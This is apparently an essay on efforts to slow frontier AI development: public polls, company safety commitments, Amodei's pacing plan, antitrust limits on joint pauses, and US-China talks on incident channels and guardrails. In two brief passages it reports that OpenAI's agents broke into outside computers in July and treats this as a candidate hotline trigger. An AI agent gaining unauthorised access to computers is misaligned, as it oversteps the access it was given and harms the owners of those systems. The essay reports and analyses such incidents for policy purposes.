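A survey can show that many people privately hold a view, and newspaper coverage then brings that fact closer to common knowledge. Polls in the United States have fairly consistently found support for slower AI development. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72 percent of voters preferred slowing AI down and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, reported in 2025 that 64 percent of American adults wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none at all.

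A politician can infer from figures like these that voters would probably tolerate an agreement. The figures are much weaker evidence of whether voters would accept a slowdown that China didn't join, or would keep supporting one that meant giving something up. Other governments also can't infer from American polls what the American government will do, since the polls were much the same while Washington was encouraging companies to build faster.

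Many AI researchers worry about the dangers of AI, but their concern is evidently a poor guide to whether they want to slow down. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which 73 percent of AI researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled biological weapons, and 86 percent about disinformation. In the same survey, roughly 35 percent said a slower pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent chose a faster one.

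Few surveys measure what people expect others to do, though this matters most in a stag hunt. Research on climate change suggests that these expectations could be badly wrong. Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in 125 countries and found that 69 percent were willing to give 1 percent of their income to fight climate change, while people guessed on average that only 43 percent of their compatriots were. Nobody knows whether AI researchers underestimate one another in the same way. The pledge proposal would begin with an anonymous survey of employees at frontier companies about the conditions under which they would walk out. The survey could also include a question about how many of their colleagues they think would join them. If the guesses turned out much lower than the true figure, publishing both numbers might do more for a truce than another statement of concern. If the guesses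 were accurate, the organisers would know that doubt about colleagues wasn't what was holding people back.

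## What has blocked agreement since 2023?

The record of what governments and companies have signed on frontier AI begins in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Bletchley Declaration committed them to little beyond further talks, so it shows that they shared a worry but not what they would give up to address it.

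### The Seoul commitments

Companies went further at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety policies before a third summit in Paris in February 2025. Each company would say what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

By METR's count, only twelve companies had published policies by the end of 2025, none of them Chinese. Most likely some signatories didn't publish one because they didn't much care and knew that nobody would punish them. Distrust of rivals can't explain the missing policies, because a company loses hardly anything by publishing one when its competitors don't. A well-funded AI company would also have the skills to write one.

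The promise not to build an intolerably risky model was far more demanding, but each company set its own risk threshold and could change it, so nobody could have told whether a company had broken the promise.

The Paris summit was less friendly, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and propaganda. A Chinese spokesman replied that Beijing opposed "drawing ideological lines", according to The Nation's *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development*.

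### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In July, OpenAI's swarm of agents broke into outside computers. On 12 September, Amodei published a plan with three steps:

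1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments help with the legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is the third.

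Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Musk also reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors test one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body to test frontier models.

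These replies commit the companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. None of the three named a rate of progress he would accept. Musk's support is particularly hard to interpret. The New Indian Express reported that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company called President Trump in August to stop a proposed self-regulator for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the three leading developers.

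The companies' actions are better evidence. OpenAI had paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Each company acted alone and could resume at any time, but a company that believed any delay would be fatal would not have stopped for even two weeks.

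In his November follow-up, Amodei turned from voluntary promises to legislation. He wanted a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to go further than a federal law, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

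A law would bind companies that prefer to race, which a voluntary agreement can't do. It would also spare Anthropic from having to judge whether its rivals' promises were sincere. But the first step had already run into trouble by November. Mowshowitz thinks that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to keep their intellectual property secret. The same conflict between inspection and secrecy makes arms control difficult, and it arose here even though the companies had volunteered to be inspected.

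Anthropic's position is also not entirely clear. In June the company said it expected to join a verified pause, but in November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic would accept a short pause and Amodei meant a long one, or if the company would join a pause but hoped one would never happen. Other developers deciding whether to trust Anthropic would want to know which explanation is right.

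### What rivals may agree under competition law

American competition law makes the second step of Amodei's plan harder. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. Courts would probably judge agreements to share safety research or use the same tests this way. But a few kinds of agreement, such as limits on output, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification. A pause is an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might well treat it as a limit on output.

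Safety may not be a defence even if a court weighs benefits and harms. An association of engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public.

A company that lost such a case would owe three times the damage. If customers proved that a joint delay had cost them $2 billion, it would owe $6 billion. The federal government could promise not to sue, but customers and state governments could still sue.

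*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that a failed safety test, instead of a general agreement to slow down, would trigger a pause. Suppose a company's new model fails a test of whether it can help with biological weapons. The company stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Everyone resumes once they have understood the danger, added safeguards and met agreed safety thresholds.

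Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. The table gives Felstead's view of the first three, and of legal mandates like the fourth.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure on each developer | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Promises that developers make to one another | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
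| Shared auditor | Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still cuts another's output |
| Legal requirement | A law that orders them to pause | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The terms that would make a pause between AI companies more effective mostly also make it legally riskier. Firm commitments, duties to notify and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to last, but they would also be the best evidence in an antitrust case that competitors had made an agreement. Only a pause required by law would be both binding and legally safe for the companies, and a legislature would have to pass that law.

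Even public offers to pause carry some antitrust risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors on a conference call that the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. A chief executive who says "we will pause if you do" has a much better motive, but a cautious lawyer would notice that the two offers are similar.

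Under competition law, companies that wanted to pause together would have no lawful way to promise it. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reported that Amodei for this reason asked for an antitrust waiver that would let frontier companies discuss joint limits on pace. But an American waiver would not protect them from European competition authorities.

Competition law explains only part of the failure to agree. Altman said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin working on safety standards, and competition law doesn't stop governments from making treaties. Alaga and Schuett also left open how dangerous a model has to be to trigger a pause and which other models count as similar. Even a perfect antitrust waiver would not settle those questions.

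### Would pacing mainly help the leaders?

Critics of Amodei's plan suspect that competition law is protecting the public from this kind of agreement. *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, remarked that if three fierce competitors in any other industry agreed on the same day to regulate how fast their products improve, people would call it a cartel. The article considered Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators credible, because they cost the company money and reduce its secrecy, but the plan's other two steps would bind its competitors.

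A second article, Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), called this a strategy of raising rivals' costs. It argued that a burden Anthropic accepts alone is a disadvantage, but becomes an advantage if the government imposes it on companies less able to bear it. The article cited the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it removed their legal competitors.

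The cost of evaluators is one example of how this could work. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales but twice the revenue of a start-up with $100 million in sales. If the law required every developer to buy the same service, few new developers would survive.

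By contrast, a speed limit on frontier models, such as a 60-day wait before using a new one for research, would slow Anthropic and OpenAI but have no noticeable effect on a start-up far from the frontier. The objection is therefore much stronger against expensive requirements for all developers than against limits on only the most capable models, though it has some force against those limits if they stop a close competitor from overtaking the leader. Governments could avoid much of the problem by exempting small developers and funding evaluators through a levy on large ones.

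Other evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic controls its regulators. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March 2026, as The New Indian Express noted. Established companies also disagree about which rules they want. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for making powerful AI broadly available so that a handful of companies and governments could not control it.

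A selfish motive among the companies supporting an agreement would not make it worthless. DuPont had substitutes to sell when the world phased out CFCs, and a company that profits from a rule has a reason to keep it. Suspicion of selfish motives does the most harm by giving governments a reason to refuse an agreement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the plan smacked of "regulatory capture", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

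### Washington's refusal and the White House Accord

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. His first reason was that the United States was leading China and "whoever wins AI, wins", as WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quoted him. A president who believed this literally would have an incentive to race even if he thought racing was dangerous. But Trump also disputed the danger, calling the alarm a hoax and saying that robots were not going to take over the world. If racing is nearly safe, even a trustworthy rival's promise to hold back is no reason to do the same.

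Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us". He was objecting to slowing down while China carries on, and someone could share that objection and still welcome a joint slowdown. It is also a fair objection to the second step of Amodei's plan, which would slow American companies before China had agreed to anything. Neither Trump nor Johnson said what the United States should do if China verifiably slowed down too.

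Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He argued that they had selfish reasons to be careful, because they would face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Liability does give a company a reason to prevent its own accidents, but it gives no such reason to worry about a rival's. In a stag hunt, each company also needs confidence that the other will slow down, and permission doesn't provide that.

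The administration's actions were less consistent than its speeches. In June it had blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for weeks because it feared users could get around their safeguards against hacking. It also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune reported. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off approach was untenable. So the government was prepared to hold back American models, even during a race with China, when the danger seemed concrete. But the United States lacked a basic capability, an AI safety law, so the government had to use export-control law to block Anthropic's models.

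On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the alarm a hoax, Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. Its deadlines for auditors and internal controls fall at the end of December and the end of January. The signatories include Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, the companies whose heads reportedly stopped the self-regulator in August.

The accord sets no limit on pace, so a company can comply fully and still train its next model as fast as before. The auditors could be useful later, because any agreement on pacing would need people who already know how to check a company's work. But because the accord requires so little, good compliance in January would be only weak evidence that these companies would accept a slowdown, while poor compliance would be stronger evidence that they would not.

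### Beijing's objections, chips and distillation

According to The Straits Times, the Chinese government also rejected any suggestion of a slowdown, while updating its own AI safety framework two days after Amodei's essay. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

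Amodei's essay made it easy for Beijing to criticise his proposal for cooperation with China. In it, he also said that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

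To help answer Lee's question, suppose American companies are nine months ahead, and chip controls hold Chinese companies to 80 percent of the American speed. Each government can let its companies continue or slow them by a third. The table shows the American lead after two years, measured in months of progress at the present American speed.

| | China continues | China slows by a third |
|---|---|---|
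| **United States continues** | 13.8 months | 20.2 months |
| **United States slows by a third** | 5.8 months | 12.2 months |

The bottom left cell shows Amodei's case for chip controls. With the controls, the United States could slow down alone for two years and still be ahead, whereas without them it would be only a month ahead. The controls therefore reduce how much the United States has to trust China. But if both countries slow down while the controls remain, the Chinese government has to accept a growing gap, and it might reasonably conclude that the controls are the real policy and the slowdown is for show.

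The table also shows why talk of winning makes agreement harder. If both governments care only about the size of the lead, one can gain only if the other loses, so no agreement can benefit both. Each does best by continuing rather than slowing down, regardless of what the other does. Both can benefit from an agreement only if they also care about the danger, which is lower when both slow down.

The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's essay fits what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. In their model, a laggard stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, and restricting its chips doesn't increase that fear. On this view, Amodei had his priorities backwards when he gave chips three paragraphs and the sharing of incident data with Beijing one sentence. The criticism is fair if the aim is to get China to agree, but Amodei also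 wanted protection in case it doesn't, and chip controls can provide some of that.

Chip controls may also make a later agreement harder to verify. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was building its own supply. American companies have no sales records for chips made in Chinese factories, and inspectors could count those chips only if Beijing let them into the factories.

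The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has damaged trust in the other direction. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

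Americans who believe the distillation accusation will expect China to exploit any agreement in the same way. Chinese officials who think distillation is normal will see an ordinary business practice treated as a crime. The two governments have no shared rule on distillation, so each can sincerely accuse the other of bad faith. A similar disagreement about what counts as "training" or "research" could wreck a pacing agreement even if both sides meant to keep it.

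Distillation also weakens the argument that China would race far ahead if the United States slowed down. A developer that learns mainly by copying a stronger model can catch up with it but can't easily get ahead. To the extent that Chinese companies depend on distillation, they would slow down when American companies did.

### From a hotline to "joint guardrails"

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", two weeks after both governments had rejected a slowdown. The two governments still had not defined what would trigger use of the channel. The Tribune compared it with the US-Soviet hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

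Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack by OpenAI's agents would meet Triolo's condition, but probably not Chan's, because it did little economic damage. A rule based on Chan's condition would therefore probably allow a government to stay silent about the year's most alarming incident.

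Triolo pointed out that each government would also need a way to collect reports from its own companies. This capability is missing but would be easy to supply. If the channel still had no trigger after a year of talks, lack of interest would explain that better than difficulty.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Bessent said that the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump went further on his return, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

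Bessent described a more definite result, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, which extends their countries' 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. The new agreement is easy to keep, since few generals want a machine to start a war without their approval, but it is nearly impossible to check from outside. A human who approves a machine's plan in ten seconds would satisfy the wording. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

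On 16 November, two days before the Asia-Pacific summit that brought Trump to Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. After the September summit, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, had told a panel that the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

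In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing America's lead. By late November he was promising them jointly with the rival he wanted to beat. In between, technology outages had been spreading in the United States, he had replaced the White House's cyber director, and voters had shown in the midterm elections that they disliked the unchecked growth of data centres. The rivalry had not eased, and nobody had solved the problem of verification. If the promise leads to anything, it will suggest that his earlier reluctance depended more on how he saw the danger and the politics than on a fixed wish to win whatever the risk. But the promise has no terms, so it could equally be a way to answer criticism at home.

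The public record of the AI talks contains surprisingly little about verification. In the test-ban talks, the two sides argued over whether there should be three inspections a year or seven, so historians can see where they got stuck. No comparable dispute appears in the AI record. Amodei and others are probably right that a pacing agreement would be hard to check, but that difficulty hasn't yet ended a negotiation between governments, which have not reached the point of writing terms that an inspector could check.

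### The countries that want rules

Governments with less to lose have asked for stronger measures. In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They wanted companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory tests and outside review. Governments would build common standards and report serious incidents to one another. The UN would consider creating a body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could verify compliance and convene states when AI passed a dangerous threshold.

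The leaders came from countries such as Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. According to The Tribune, the United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign. The pattern roughly fits an incentive problem, since the countries with the most advanced AI industries would give up the most, but there are exceptions. Canada and the Emirates have their own AI developers, while India has no frontier developer and stayed out partly to keep its options open.

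Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham hopes to secure during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Unlike the September call, it would go before a group that includes both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so either country could block any rule it opposed.
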